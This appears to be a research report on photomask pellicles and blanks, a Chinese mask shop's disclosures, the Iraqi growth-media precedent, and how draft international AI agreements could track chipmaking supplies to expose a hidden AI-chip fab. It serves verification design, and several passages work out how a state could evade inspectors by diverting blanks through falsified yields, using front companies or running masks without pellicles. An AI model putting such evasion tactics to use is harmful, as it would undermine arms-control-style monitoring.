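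The blurring works because the light from each point of the pattern spreads out before it reaches the film. An immersion lens with a numerical aperture of 1.35 and fourfold reduction accepts light leaving the mask at up to about 20 degrees from the vertical (sin θ = 1.35/4). At the film, 6.3 mm from the mask, this cone of light is about 4.5 mm wide. A particle 90 micrometres wide covers (0.09/4.5)², or 0.04 percent, of the cone's area. According to SPIE, calculations for an older generation of scanners also found particles smaller than 90 micrometres harmless at this distance.

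The film's thickness determines how much light it reflects. Some light reflects off the top surface and some off the bottom, and the second reflection travels an extra optical distance of 2nd, where n is the film's refractive index and d its thickness. Only the reflection off the top reverses its phase, so the two cancel when the extra distance is a whole number m of wavelengths. With no reflection, nearly all the light goes through:

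2nd = mλ, and so d = mλ / (2n).

A fluoropolymer film with a refractive index near 1.4 at 193 nm has its fourth transmission peak (m = 4) at a thickness of 4 × 193 / (2 × 1.4), or about 276 nm. At a thickness halfway between two peaks, the film would transmit only about 89 percent of the light.

The measurements in *Pellicle for ArF excimer laser photolithography* (Sakurai, Shirasaki and colleagues, 1999) are consistent with this. Transmission through a real pellicle rose and fell regularly with wavelength and exceeded 99.5 percent at the peak. According to the formula, a 276 nm film loses half a percent of the light if it is 4 or 5 nm too thick or too thin. The maker therefore has to hold the thickness to within a few nanometres across a sheet about 14 cm long.

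Thin films suit immersion lithography because so much of the light crosses them at an angle. According to SPIE, pellicles are usually about one micrometre thick, which corresponds to m = 15 at 193 nm. A film of that thickness loses about 10 percent of the light arriving at 20 degrees, because that angle is far off the transmission peak. The 276 nm film loses only about 1.5 percent. This may be why Shin-Etsu MicroSi's *Pellicles* lists separate grades for KrF, dry ArF and immersion ArF.

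### Frames, haze and wear

A pellicle frame that isn't flat can bend the mask. SPIE reports that pellicles have shifted parts of a mask's pattern by around 100 nm, or 25 nm on the wafer, which is more than the 20 nm gaps between some of SMIC's wires. Flatter frames and softer adhesives reduce the bending. Many mask shops used to measure pattern placement before they mounted the pellicle, so they missed these errors. The worst case for a fab that splits a layer between two masks is that the frames bend the two masks differently.

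The frame also has tiny holes that keep the air pressure equal on both sides of the film. Makers drill them very small or give them a winding path to keep particles out.

Haze is a bigger nuisance at 193 nm. The light drives reactions between trace chemicals on the mask, and small crystals grow on the pattern under the pellicle, where they are in focus. The chemicals come from cleaning residues, the surrounding air and the pellicle's frame and adhesive. Shin-Etsu coats some of its frames with a polymer to control ion release. 冠石科技, the Chinese mask maker, is developing a cleaning process that leaves less sulfate and ammonium on the mask.

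Sakurai and colleagues estimated that the film itself could withstand 70,000 joules per square centimetre, enough to expose 480,000 wafers. The laser slowly etches the surface, which makes the film thinner and rougher without changing its chemistry. The thinning moves the film off its transmission peak, and by the formula above, a film 10 nm thinner would transmit about 2 percent less light.

Haze usually forces a change of pellicle much earlier. The Taiwanese memory maker Inotera had so much trouble with haze that its target was 20,000 wafers before the first cleaning, according to *Solution for Reticle Haze Prevention*, a case study by Entegris, which sells a remedy. *Characterization and reduction of pellicle degradation due to haze formation* describes a sudden increase in haze at a flash-memory manufacturer. Its engineers redesigned the frame to leave more room between the pattern and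 the pellicle's edge, and a mask could then take much more light between cleanings.

To clean the pattern, a mask shop has to remove the pellicle and then mount a new one. Photronics' *Mask Cleaning & Replacement Services* lists inspection and repair in between and, for phase-shift masks, a new measurement of phase and transmission. Some shops complete the work within a day. According to Compugraphics' *Pellicle Replacement*, a single damaged pellicle often stops a production line.

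### Who makes ArF pellicles

Mitsui Chemicals has sold pellicles since 1984. On 1 July 2023, it took over Asahi Kasei's pellicle business, which had a plant in Nobeoka in southern Japan. Mitsui Chemicals (2023) describes that business as the leader in pellicles for flat-panel displays, with a good reputation in DUV pellicles, which customers use mainly for ArF immersion. Mitsui already considered itself a leader in advanced DUV pellicles. The takeover reduced the number of large ArF pellicle makers in Japan from three to two, Mitsui and Shin-Etsu.

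Neither Mitsui Chemicals nor Shin-Etsu publishes its market share. Mitsui makes claims about its rank, and its stated ambition to become the world's largest "diversified" pellicle maker covers display pellicles and the very different EUV pellicles as well as ArF ones.

South Korea's main maker is FST, also known as Fine Semitech. In *가장 적극적인 EUV 전용 소재/장비사*, a note from the broker Daishin, Lee (2021) puts FST's share of the ArF pellicle market, including immersion grades, at about 80 percent, but doesn't specify whether that market is Korean or global. Asia Business Daily's *FST Expected to Expand EUV Segment Based on ArF Pellicle Dominance* reports another broker's forecast that FST's pellicle sales will rise 17.5 percent to 130 billion won in 2026. That implies sales of about 111 billion won, or 80 million dollars, in 2025.

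An 80 percent world market share for FST is hard to reconcile with the market-research figures. Market Glass (2025) forecasts that the ArF pellicle market will grow 9.7 percent a year to reach 676 million dollars in 2030, which implies a market of 388 million in 2024. FST's entire pellicle business, including display pellicles, would be about a fifth of that.

But the market-research figures are doubtful. Market Glass puts the 2024 market for all pellicles at 742 million dollars, and QYResearch's *Photomask Pellicle Global Market Share Ranking* puts it at 884 million. A Korean research firm quoted by Asia Business Daily counts 15,000 EUV pellicles as 5 percent of all pellicles, which implies a total of 300,000. It also prices an EUV pellicle at 20 to 30 million won, more than 50 times the price of an ArF pellicle, so an ArF pellicle costs at most about 400,000 to 600,000 won, or 290 to 430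 dollars. At those prices, 300,000 pellicles would be worth only 86 to 130 million dollars. If the 300,000 covers the whole world, FST could have a very large share after all.

FST probably leads in Korea, where Samsung is its largest customer. *펠리클 맛집* (어규진, 2020), another broker's note, adds that Samsung's expansion in Xi'an, China, was increasing FST's sales. Some lawful demand for Korean pellicles therefore comes from foreign-owned fabs in China.

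DIResearch's *Global Photomask Pellicle Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) lists five more makers, including S&S Tech, the Finnish company Canatu and the American company Micro Lithography. As with blanks, the list mixes different products. S&S Tech is known for developing EUV pellicles, and Canatu makes carbon nanotube films for EUV pellicles. Micro Lithography is an established supplier of ordinary pellicles, but it is unclear how many immersion-grade pellicles it sells.

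DIResearch's list includes no Chinese company, and none is known to sell immersion-grade pellicles in volume. 冠石科技 writes that China's mask industry imports most of its main materials, and lists "optical film", presumably pellicles, among the materials a mask shop needs. Small Chinese makers may exist, since lists like DIResearch's tend to omit firms without foreign customers.

### The polymer is not a better place to look

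Few companies make fluoropolymers clear enough for 193 nm light. AGC sells one called CYTOP, and SPIE names forms of Teflon as another common choice. CYTOP dissolves in fluorinated solvents, so a pellicle maker can spread the solution on a flat plate, let it dry and peel off the film. Its data sheet on Knowde, an online chemical catalogue, lists other uses, including insulating layers in chips.

Inspectors would struggle to find an undeclared pellicle maker by tracking the polymer, because the quantities are tiny. A film measuring 110 by 140 mm and 276 nm thick has a volume of about 4 cubic millimetres and, at roughly twice the density of water, weighs 8.5 milligrams. The hypothetical immersion fab described earlier kept two copies of each mask in one 83-mask set, so it would need 166 pellicles a year, containing 1.4 grams of polymer. Even if the maker wasted 99 percent of the material, it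 would need only 140 grams, which a laboratory could order for research without attracting attention.

A state that wanted to make its own pellicles would need a clean room, flat frames, a suitable adhesive and good control of the film's thickness. Doing all of this well enough for commercial customers is difficult, but a pellicle has no pattern-defining layer, as a blank does, and small particles on it don't print. So China could probably make a usable ArF pellicle sooner than a top-grade ArF blank, though no public record shows how long a new maker would take.

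A hidden fab might also get by with KrF pellicles, which inspectors would have less reason to track. If the film is a similar fluoropolymer, it should still pass at least about 89 percent of 193 nm light, and the fab could make up the loss with longer exposures. Uneven film thickness is a harder problem. Away from a transmission peak, each nanometre of variation can change the brightness by half a percent, which makes some lines wider than others. The fab could measure the pellicles and keep only the most even ones.

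### Running without pellicles

According to TechInsights, early attempts to print wafers one exposure field (the area a scanner prints at once) at a time sometimes had yields of zero, because every field repeated the mask's defects. The damage from a particle on a bare mask depends on how many chips the mask holds. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV Pellicles Finally Ready* gives the worst-case loss from one particle as 4 percent with 25 chips on the mask, 50 percent with two and 100 percent with one. A large AI processor can fill the whole mask, so making it without a pellicle risks the largest loss.

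Commercial fabs have little reason to take this risk with DUV masks. Semiconductor Engineering gives an average price of about $100,000 for a leading-edge optical mask, and an ArF pellicle costs less than half a percent of that.

EUV production provides the best evidence of what happens without pellicles. Samsung and TSMC started making EUV chips without them because suitable ones weren't ready, and yields ranged from satisfactory to poor. Intel, which tends to make large chips, chose to wait. *EUV Lithography Without Pellicles* (Chen, 2025) reports that EUV users still generally went without pellicles in September 2025 because the light damages them within days.

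These fabs rely on frequent checks. *Defect Management for EUV Without Pellicles* describes a procedure in which the fab exposes a special test wafer with the mask and looks for defects that repeat in every field. If it finds any, it cleans the mask and tests it again. Chen, in *Mask Contamination*, suggests a check might be needed about every 100 wafers. He also collects estimates of how often a new particle lands on an EUV mask. Micron assumed one every 20,000 wafers, ASML's target was one every 10,000, and SK Hynix once reported as many as one a day, or about one every 1,400 wafers.

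These rates allow a rough estimate for an immersion fab making one large processor per field. If the fab checks each mask every 100 wafers, a particle spoils 50 wafers on average before the fab finds it. At one particle every 10,000 wafers, each mask spoils 50/10,000, or 0.5 percent, of the wafers. With 83 unprotected masks, 0.995 to the power of 83, or 66 percent, of the wafers survive. The table compares this with an EUV fab that leaves the pellicle off 16 EUV masks and keeps it on the rest.

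| One new particle per mask every | Wafers lost with 16 bare masks | Wafers lost with 83 bare masks |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 wafers | 4% | 19% |
| 10,000 wafers | 8% | 34% |
| 1,400 wafers | 44% | 95% |

Chipmakers have succeeded in EUV production without pellicles, but that is only partly reassuring for an immersion fab, which would have to protect several times as many masks by other means. Those masks might also pick up particles at a higher rate, since DUV scanners have never had to keep bare masks clean in volume production.

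However, the estimate assumes that every particle is fatal. Some particles land on empty parts of the pattern, and coarse masks tolerate small ones. If the fab finds a particle before etching the wafers, the fab can strip the resist and expose them again. Semiconductor Engineering notes that memory makers can add spare circuits to work around such defects. AI processors contain many identical cores, and a manufacturer can often switch off a faulty one.

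Checking every 20 wafers instead of every 100 would also help, cutting the loss from 34 to 8 percent at a rate of one particle every 10,000 wafers. But a fab that processes 10,000 wafers a year would need 41,500 checks a year, or about 114 a day, instead of 8,300 a year.

Cleaning would not wear out the masks quickly. If a mask exposes 10,000 wafers a year and picks up one particle every 10,000 wafers, it would need cleaning about once a year. EUV masks may last only about ten cleanings, but Chen cites an estimate that optical masks last five times as long.

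A state could probably tolerate these losses. A 34 percent loss would leave about 400,000 of the 600,000 large processors on 10,000 wafers, before counting losses from other defects. But the state would more likely start by putting the pellicles it had on the masks with the finest features and leaving the coarser masks bare.

### What pellicle orders could reveal

There are promisingly few suppliers to check. Mitsui, Shin-Etsu and FST probably account for most ArF pellicles, and Micro Lithography is a fourth company to check. All four are in countries that are unlikely to help China hide a fab. Shin-Etsu, at least, may also know more about the grade than a blank maker would, because its immersion pellicles are a separate product from its dry ArF ones.

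Lawful demand is a much bigger problem. Nearly every DUV mask gets a pellicle, whatever chip it is for, and 166 pellicles would be less than 0.1 percent of the 300,000 total. Only 70 to 108 of the 166 would have to be immersion grade. Mask shops also damage some pellicles and replace others, so they can easily explain extra orders.

Pellicle orders are more informative than blank orders in one way, because a fab replaces pellicles more often as it exposes more wafers. At 10,000 wafers a year, the hypothetical fab would rarely need to replace one. At 100,000 wafers, or about six million processors, it would have to clean each of its 45 to 64 ArF masks five times a year if haze appeared every 20,000 wafers. Fitting a new pellicle each time would take 225 to 320 pellicles a year. Better haze control could reduce that number severalfold, so inspectors couldn't calculate a fab's output from its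 pellicle orders, but a large increase in orders without new designs would still be a reason to ask questions.

Pellicles are cheap to stockpile, and the main limit is their age. A ten-year supply for the hypothetical fab at its lower output is 1,660 pellicles, which would cost about 600,000 dollars. The fluoropolymer is very stable, but the adhesive can harden or release vapours that cause haze, and the thin film is easy to tear. Compugraphics lists age among the reasons for replacing a pellicle. A state with its own mask shop could store frames and film without adhesive and glue them together later. Finished pellicles might not keep as long as uncoated blanks, so the fab could need new pellicles while it still had plenty of blanks.

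Pellicle records may be most useful as a check on declared mask shops. In the earlier example, a shop diverted 100 blanks by overstating its scrap. If it made those blanks into masks for a hidden fab and mounted pellicles on them, it would use 100 more pellicles than its declared output required. To hide this, it would have to falsify its pellicle records as well as its scrap records, and inspectors could check the pellicle records against the number of used frames. The shop could avoid the discrepancy by delivering the masks without pellicles.

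## Ningbo Guanshi: what a lawful Chinese mask shop buys

Mask shops seldom publish much about their operations, but Ningbo Guanshi, a Chinese merchant mask maker, has had to. Its parent company, 冠石科技 (Guanshi Technology) of Nanjing, mainly makes parts for display screens. When the parent applied to sell up to 700 million yuan of new shares, mostly to finish the mask plant, the Shanghai Stock Exchange sent it a list of questions. The company's March 2026 reply describes the plant's machines, products, customers and costs in about 160 pages. The exchange cleared the sale in June, according to 冠石科技's *关于2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票申请获得上海证券交易所审核意见的公告* (2026), though China's securities regulator still had to register it.

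The company wrote the reply to win approval, so it had reason to describe its progress favourably. But its underwriter had to vouch for the contents, and says it interviewed the main mask customers, sent them written confirmation requests and counted stock, much as an arms-control inspector would.

### What the plant is meant to make

Builders completed the factory buildings in June 2024, and the first mask writer arrived a month later. The shop had 125 employees at the end of 2025, and some of its senior engineers came from the mask shops of TSMC and SMIC. The whole project will cost 1.93 billion yuan, or about 270 million dollars, and should eventually produce 12,450 masks a year.

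| Mask type | Chip generations | Masks a year | Planned price (yuan) | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium binary, written by laser | 350–130 nm | 5,100 | 6,200 | 4% |
| Chromium binary, written by electron beam | 180–65 nm | 2,200 | 16,000 | 4% |
| KrF phase-shift | 130–55 nm | 2,500 | 72,800 | 21% |
| ArF phase-shift | 110–28 nm | 1,650 | 210,000 | 41% |
| ArF immersion phase-shift | 55–28 nm | 1,000 | 260,000 | 30% |

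ArF masks would make up only 21 percent of the plates but 71 percent of the sales, so the plant can't cover its costs without buying thousands of the blanks that a hidden fab would also need. Its 2,650 ArF masks a year would be enough for about 40 to 60 mask sets like SMIC's.

A shop that can make 28 nm immersion masks could probably make some of the masks for SMIC's N+3, because multipatterning leaves each mask with a pitch not much finer than a 28 nm chip's. The harder part would be placing the patterns accurately enough for several masks to line up.

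### How far it has got

By the end of February 2026, the shop had sold 21.9 million yuan of masks in total, less than a third of the 68 million it forecasts for its first year of production. It was making some masks for 65 nm and older chips in volume. One customer had finished testing 55 nm masks in its own fab, and another had begun testing 40 nm samples. Engineers were still setting up the equipment for 28 nm.

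The shop had sold almost no ArF masks and no immersion masks. The reply lists its ArF sales as 71,200 yuan in one table and 79,000 yuan in another. Either figure is less than half the planned price of a single ArF mask, so the money may have been for test pieces or for part of the work on a mask.

In a profit warning for the first half of 2026, the parent company forecast a net loss of 35 to 52.5 million yuan and blamed it mainly on the mask plant, where output was still rising only gradually in the summer.

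An order from this shop for several hundred immersion blanks would therefore have looked odd in early 2026. It will look less odd if the plant grows as planned, from 160 ArF masks in its first year of production to 600, 1,750 and 2,650 in the next three years. An inspector watching for sudden jumps in blank orders would then see an innocent one every year.

### Its suppliers and what it pays them

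冠石科技 writes that it buys its quartz blanks and pellicles from well-known Japanese and Korean companies, and that its suppliers are much the same as those of its listed Chinese rivals. It also has some backup suppliers. Masks for 28 nm chips need a higher grade of blank, which it expects to buy from the same suppliers. A blank maker would therefore see a known customer moving to a better grade, as any growing mask shop does.

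The parent company has also set up a Japanese subsidiary to help it keep up with new technology. There is no sign that this subsidiary buys blanks. If such a subsidiary did, the blank maker might record a sale within Japan, and inspectors would have to trace the blanks from there.

The company doesn't disclose how many blanks it buys, what each costs or how many it keeps in stock. It forecasts spending 203 million yuan a year on materials at full output, mainly on blanks and pellicles. Sun and Ao use a ratio of blanks to total material spending of 90 percent, taken from Luwei, which mostly makes display masks. At that ratio, the plant would spend about 183 million yuan a year on blanks, or 21 percent of its sales. This is within the 18 to 27 percent that their estimate of the Chinese blank market implies, which gives the estimate some support.

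The forecast also suggests that the 2,000 dollars assumed earlier for an ArF blank is too low. If chromium blanks cost 200 dollars each and the shop spoils one in five, the rest of the 183 million yuan would pay for about 6,400 phase-shift blanks at roughly 3,700 dollars each. That is an average for KrF and ArF blanks, and the ArF ones probably cost more. At 3,700 dollars, the Cheonan plant's sales in 2024 would amount to about 160 blanks, not 300.

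### Plates the shop never bought

A blank maker's sales records would name the customer or another buyer, not Ningbo Guanshi, for many of the plates the shop processes. In 2024, all the shop's mask revenue came from contract processing, in which the customer supplies the material and pays only for the work. In the first nine months of 2025, the shop bought the material for only about half of its mask sales by value.

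冠石科技 also delivered partly processed masks to three of its early customers, one of which accounts for 88 percent of its mask sales to date. Another site presumably completed them. An inspector would have to record every plate that enters or leaves the building, whoever owns it, and match the partly processed ones with the next site's records.

### The other buyers

Several other Chinese merchant shops are moving towards the same grades. 冠石科技 summarises their progress from their public statements, some from 2024 or 2025.

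| Shop | Masks it can make | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Luwei (路维光电) | 180 nm in volume; some customer approvals at 90 nm | trial production at 40 nm, then 28 nm |
| Qingyi (清溢光电) | 180 nm in volume; 150 nm in small volume | a plant for 25,120 masks a year, down to 65 nm |
| Longtu (龙图光罩) | 130 nm; 90 nm moving into volume | samples at 65 nm; equipment for 40 nm |
| 迪思微 | 90 nm | a 40 nm line, opened in July 2024 |
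| 中微掩模 | 130 nm | working towards 40 nm |
| Anhui Jingmei (安徽晶镁) | none yet | a 12-billion-yuan plant, begun in October 2025 |

Chinese makers now supply about 10 percent of the chip masks used in China, and only 3 percent of the high-end ones. 冠石科技 cites forecasts that their share will reach 40 to 45 percent by 2030, while the market grows from 18.7 billion yuan to between 21 and 24 billion. Chinese makers' sales would rise about fivefold. Many of these masks would replace imports, so blank shipments to Chinese mask shops could multiply without a similar rise in chip production.

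According to 冠石科技, SMIC makes most of its masks for chips below 28 nm itself, so none of these merchants is likely to be China's main lawful buyer of top-grade ArF blanks.

SMIC has recently begun to buy masks for its older processes from merchant mask shops. As it hands over that work, its own shop will need fewer chromium and KrF blanks, and top-grade ArF blanks will make up a larger share of its orders. A shop serving a hidden fab would be expected to show the same pattern, so the pattern will become a weaker reason for suspicion.

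### A material balance for the ArF masks

Ningbo Guanshi's planned output can show how much a shop of this size could hide. The company doesn't disclose its yield, the share of blanks that become good masks, so the yields in this illustration are assumptions. The number of blanks needed is the number of good masks divided by the yield:

2,650 / 0.80 = 3,313 blanks, and

2,650 / 0.70 = 3,786 blanks.

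A shop that achieved a yield of 80 percent but reported 70 could buy 3,786 blanks, use 3,313 and divert 473. If a hidden mask shop spoiled 30 percent of the diverted blanks, it would have about 330 good masks, enough for the ArF layers of five to seven mask sets. The 473 blanks would last the hypothetical immersion fab about two years, given the spares and rejects assumed earlier. By understating its yield on immersion masks alone, the shop could divert 179 blanks, which is within the range of 140 to 216 top-grade blanks that the fab would use in a year.

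An outside estimate of the yield would not be precise enough. To be sure that no more than 50 ArF blanks had gone missing, inspectors would have to know the yield to within about 1.2 percentage points, and it probably varies by more than that from month to month, especially in a new plant.

Some blanks also have legitimate uses that produce no sale. Customers take six to nine months to approve a mask shop's product and need samples to test. The shop also runs quartz plates through its etching machine to check for particles, and has applied for a patent on a better way of doing so. The full balance is therefore:

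opening stock + plates received = masks delivered + samples + test plates + rejects + closing stock.

Half-finished masks count as delivered when they leave. If the right-hand side is smaller, plates are missing.

### Checking the rejects

Checking the rejects works much better than estimating the yield. In the example, the shop reports 1,136 rejects (3,786 − 2,650) but has only 663, so 42 percent of them don't exist. If each blank carried a serial number that its maker reported to the inspectors, they could ask to see ten rejects picked at random from the list. The chance that all ten exist is 0.58^10, or about half a percent. If the shop had diverted only 50 blanks, checking about 40 rejects would give a 95 percent chance of catching the diversion.

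Without serial numbers, the shop could show inspectors the same broken plate twice or pass off a cheap chromium reject as an ArF one. Inspectors would also need the blank makers' lists of serial numbers, since a shop could engrave a false number on an old plate.

Inspection logs would make it harder to invent rejects. The plant has six machines that measure masks and six that find defects, and 冠石科技 lists traceable production data as a requirement for a working line. A genuine reject should have an entry in the mask writer's log, measurements, and an image of a defect that is still visible on the plate. Blanks rejected before writing would have fewer records, so a shop that reported many of them would deserve a closer look.

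The obstacle is that a rejected mask still carries a customer's circuit, so a shop that has promised to protect its customers' designs will want to destroy it quickly. Inspectors could ask the shop to lock up rejected masks and destroy them only after a check, which at this scale would mean storing about a hundred masks a month.

### Who writes the hidden fab's masks

A hidden mask shop would need its own electron-beam writer to pattern diverted blanks, and the sellers of these machines already examine their customers closely. 冠石科技 bought all its key equipment abroad, mostly from a handful of companies. Before quoting a price, these suppliers looked into its shareholders, staff, finances and technical ability, then sent its details to their own governments for review. Delivery took between 18 and 48 months. The company mentions no such review for blanks or pellicles, so tracking writer sales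 would probably be a better way to find a new hidden shop than tracking sales of those materials.

A declared shop could avoid this by making the masks itself. Ningbo Guanshi plans to have five mask writers that can together make 13,500 masks a year, or 2,700 each. The hypothetical fab's 332 blanks would take up about 12 percent of one writer's time, or somewhat more because dense patterns take longer to write. The shop would secretly ship the good masks and report them as rejects, which the same check of serial numbers would expose.

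The check would fail if the hidden fab ordered its masks through a front company. The shop would buy the blanks, make the masks and report the sale truthfully, so every plate would be accounted for. The shop might not know that it was helping the hidden fab. 冠石科技 identifies most of its mask customers only by number, and considers it an advantage that merchant shops keep chip designers' information separate from the fabs.

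Inspectors would then have to look at the orders themselves. One design that needed 35 to 54 immersion masks would stand out at a shop whose 28 nm designs need about ten each, although the buyer could split the order between several shops. At Ningbo Guanshi's planned prices, the ArF masks in one set would cost 11 to 16 million yuan, which is a lot for an unknown design company to spend. The order should also name the fab that will use the masks, and inspectors could go there and ask to see them.

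## Supplier records as evidence: Iraq's growth media and the draft AI treaties

Purchase records for growth media, an ordinary laboratory supply, helped to expose Iraq's secret biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and a new UN Special Commission sent inspectors to check that it did. Iraq maintained that its biological work had been basic research by ten people. In 1991 the inspectors visited Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal-feed plant, and found no conclusive evidence of weapons work there.

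### The growth medium Iraq could not explain

Growth medium is a mixture of nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria. The Middle East Policy Council dates the breakthrough to late 1994, when the Commission discovered that an Iraqi government import agency had bought large amounts of medium, supposedly for the Ministry of Health. In an April 1995 report, the United Nations put these imports at nearly 39 tonnes in 1988 alone. Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year, so this was enough for about 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years, and the hospitals could have used about one tonne in that time.

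The packaging was also wrong for hospitals, which normally buy medium in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg because it spoils quickly once opened. This order came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order covered only a few of the types that hospitals need and left out the ones they use most. The types it included were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin.

Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. But the Commission had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, and the Ministry of Health had kept buying small packs through its own import division. In one case the ministry bought a few kilograms of two media only months after the other agency had bought 2.25 tonnes of them.

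Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of growth medium still in storage. Iraq claimed that the other 17 tonnes had gone to hospitals, and that after the war rioters had destroyed all of it and the paperwork. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had tried to replace the losses, although plenty of good medium was left. Iraq produced delivery documents and later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

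On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) says inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing medium. In August, the general who had overseen the weapons programmes fled to Jordan. Days later, Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

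Supplier records therefore contributed much to the first admission but probably little to the second. UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003), a review by the commission that later took over the inspections, lists information from former suppliers about equipment and growth medium among the evidence the inspectors had collected by 1995. In 1996, Iraq demolished Al Hakam under UN supervision and destroyed about 28 tonnes of medium and chemical ingredients.

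### Which of Iraq's circumstances apply to blanks and pellicles

The suppliers were outside Iraq, so Iraq couldn't alter their records. They could also report attempted orders that were never filled. One potential supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied. The known makers of immersion-grade blanks and pellicles are outside China, so their records offer the same advantage today.

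There are also far fewer suppliers to ask about mask blanks, and two Japanese companies could supply most of the answers about top-grade ArF blanks. UNMOVIC (2005) counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990, without naming the firms that sold the growth medium. Collecting the suppliers' records depended on their governments, some of which were slow. The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) reports that the Commission was still waiting for several governments to answer questions about Iraq's purchases.

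Iraq's tiny lawful need for growth media is the circumstance that applies least to mask blanks. Iraq's suspicious purchase was 195 times what its hospitals used in a year, whereas the hypothetical hidden fab's top-grade blanks would amount to only 4 to 7 percent of what Ningbo Guanshi alone would use for its planned ArF masks. The packaging would not reveal the hidden fab either, because it would need the same plates in the same boxes as everyone else.

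Inspectors in Iraq also had unusual powers. The Security Council gave them access to sites throughout the country and kept an oil embargo in place while they worked. Iraq had to explain its purchases, and the Commission didn't have to prove what they were for. In 1998, Iraq demanded that the Commission either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. The Commission refused because Iraq controlled the best information. China has a veto in the Security Council, so inspectors could have such powers in China only if China agreed.

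Even with these powers, discovery came six years after the main purchase. By then Iraq had made its weapons and, by its own account, destroyed them. In six years, a hidden fab that processed 10,000 wafers a year could make 3.6 million large processors, counting defective ones. Supplier records would have to reach inspectors much sooner to be useful in an AI agreement.

### What the draft agreements would monitor

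The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. Article VI would require a technical body to monitor factories that make or might make AI chips, as well as "key inputs to chip production", partly to prevent anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain.

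Monitoring would run from the fabrication of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, through testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could sell equipment for making AI chips to one another only if the agreement's executive council approved unanimously, and sales to countries outside the agreement would normally be refused.

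Neither Article VI nor its notes mention masks, blanks or pellicles. The notes suggest starting with memory, logic chips and the later production steps, "along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". They describe the supply chain as narrow because TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, only ASML makes EUV scanners, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. A hidden Chinese fab using immersion scanners would need neither TSMC nor EUV. Memory would be the only one of these bottlenecks left, and the fab's owner might accept slower memory.

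An annex, still to be written, would define which factories and hardware the article covers, and it could list blanks and pellicles as "key inputs". Without an explicit entry, they probably wouldn't be covered, because Article VI doesn't restrict parties from selling each other equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips. A Japanese company selling ArF blanks to a Chinese mask shop could truthfully say that they were suitable for phone chips.

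Article VIII might also affect blanks because it restricts research into "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components", which could include work on better blanks. If China complied, this could delay a domestic supply of immersion-grade blanks. But the article doesn't specify whether mask materials count, and a state already hiding a fab would have little reason to obey.

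Other proposals pay less attention to how chips are made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. One goal is to ensure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large hidden collection of chips. The paper's summary of the layers names no chipmaking supplies, but the last three layers could still expose a hidden fab, since many people would have to work in it.

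In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because such centres may be hard to detect and many small ones may soon be able to work together as one. Inspectors would count existing chips, or register new ones as they leave the fab, and then monitor them. The paper's summary discusses the supply chain as a whole and doesn't single out masks or EUV. The method works for chips from declared fabs, but the register would miss any made in a hidden fab.

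*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) addresses the different problem of showing that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. It recommends neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets. Blank makers would need something similar, since a supplier won't want its rivals to see its customer list. A neutral body could compare the suppliers' lists with the mask shops' and tell governments only about the plates that didn't match.

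### What reporting would require

Iraq's imports again provide a precedent. In October 1996, a UN system for monitoring them came into force under Security Council resolution 1051. The Commission had planned for Iraq to notify it of imports that could have a military use. Inspectors would then tag the goods at the declared user's site and record them. They could also look for undeclared goods at border crossings or anywhere else.

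Exporting countries reported too. By March 1998, Britain had issued nine licences for growth medium under this system, confirmed that each order was for medical use and notified the UN, according to Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament. A table in another ministerial answer in Hansard (1998) lists the date, quantity, recipient and stated use for each recent licence. The first listed is for 10 kg for the World Health Organization.

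Makers of ArF blanks could report the same four details, along with the grade, the type of resist and a serial number for each plate. They should also report samples, trial output and orders they turned down. Pellicle makers could put the serial number on the frame.

Any database could handle such a register. If all of China's estimated spending on chip blanks in 2025 went on phase-shift blanks at about 3,700 dollars each, China bought roughly 130,000 to 190,000 plates.

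Serial numbers are useful even when a record-keeper is dishonest, because gaps in a sequence are hard to hide. In 2002, Iraq gave UN inspectors a ledger of the letters of credit that its agencies had opened for imports. UNMOVIC's *Compendium* reports that inspectors used the serial numbers to find that the ledger lacked 69 purchases for 1983, 56 for 1985 and 14 for 1987. Makers of mask blanks could number their invoices as well as their plates, so that inspectors could detect missing records in the same way.

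Article V of the draft agreement has rules for AI chips that would also suit mask blanks. Each country would have to update its register of chips at least every 90 days and announce planned transfers at least 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction. If negotiators applied this rule to blanks, a mask shop would have to account for every reject until an inspector saw it destroyed. Inspectors could leave the stored rejects under seal between visits. According to the draft's notes, nuclear facilities already have more than 23,000 such seals.

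The 14-day rule would not work for finished masks, because a mask shop sometimes has to deliver the first ones within a day of receiving the design. The rule could apply to shipments of new blanks, which shops order for stock, and shops could report mask deliveries afterwards.

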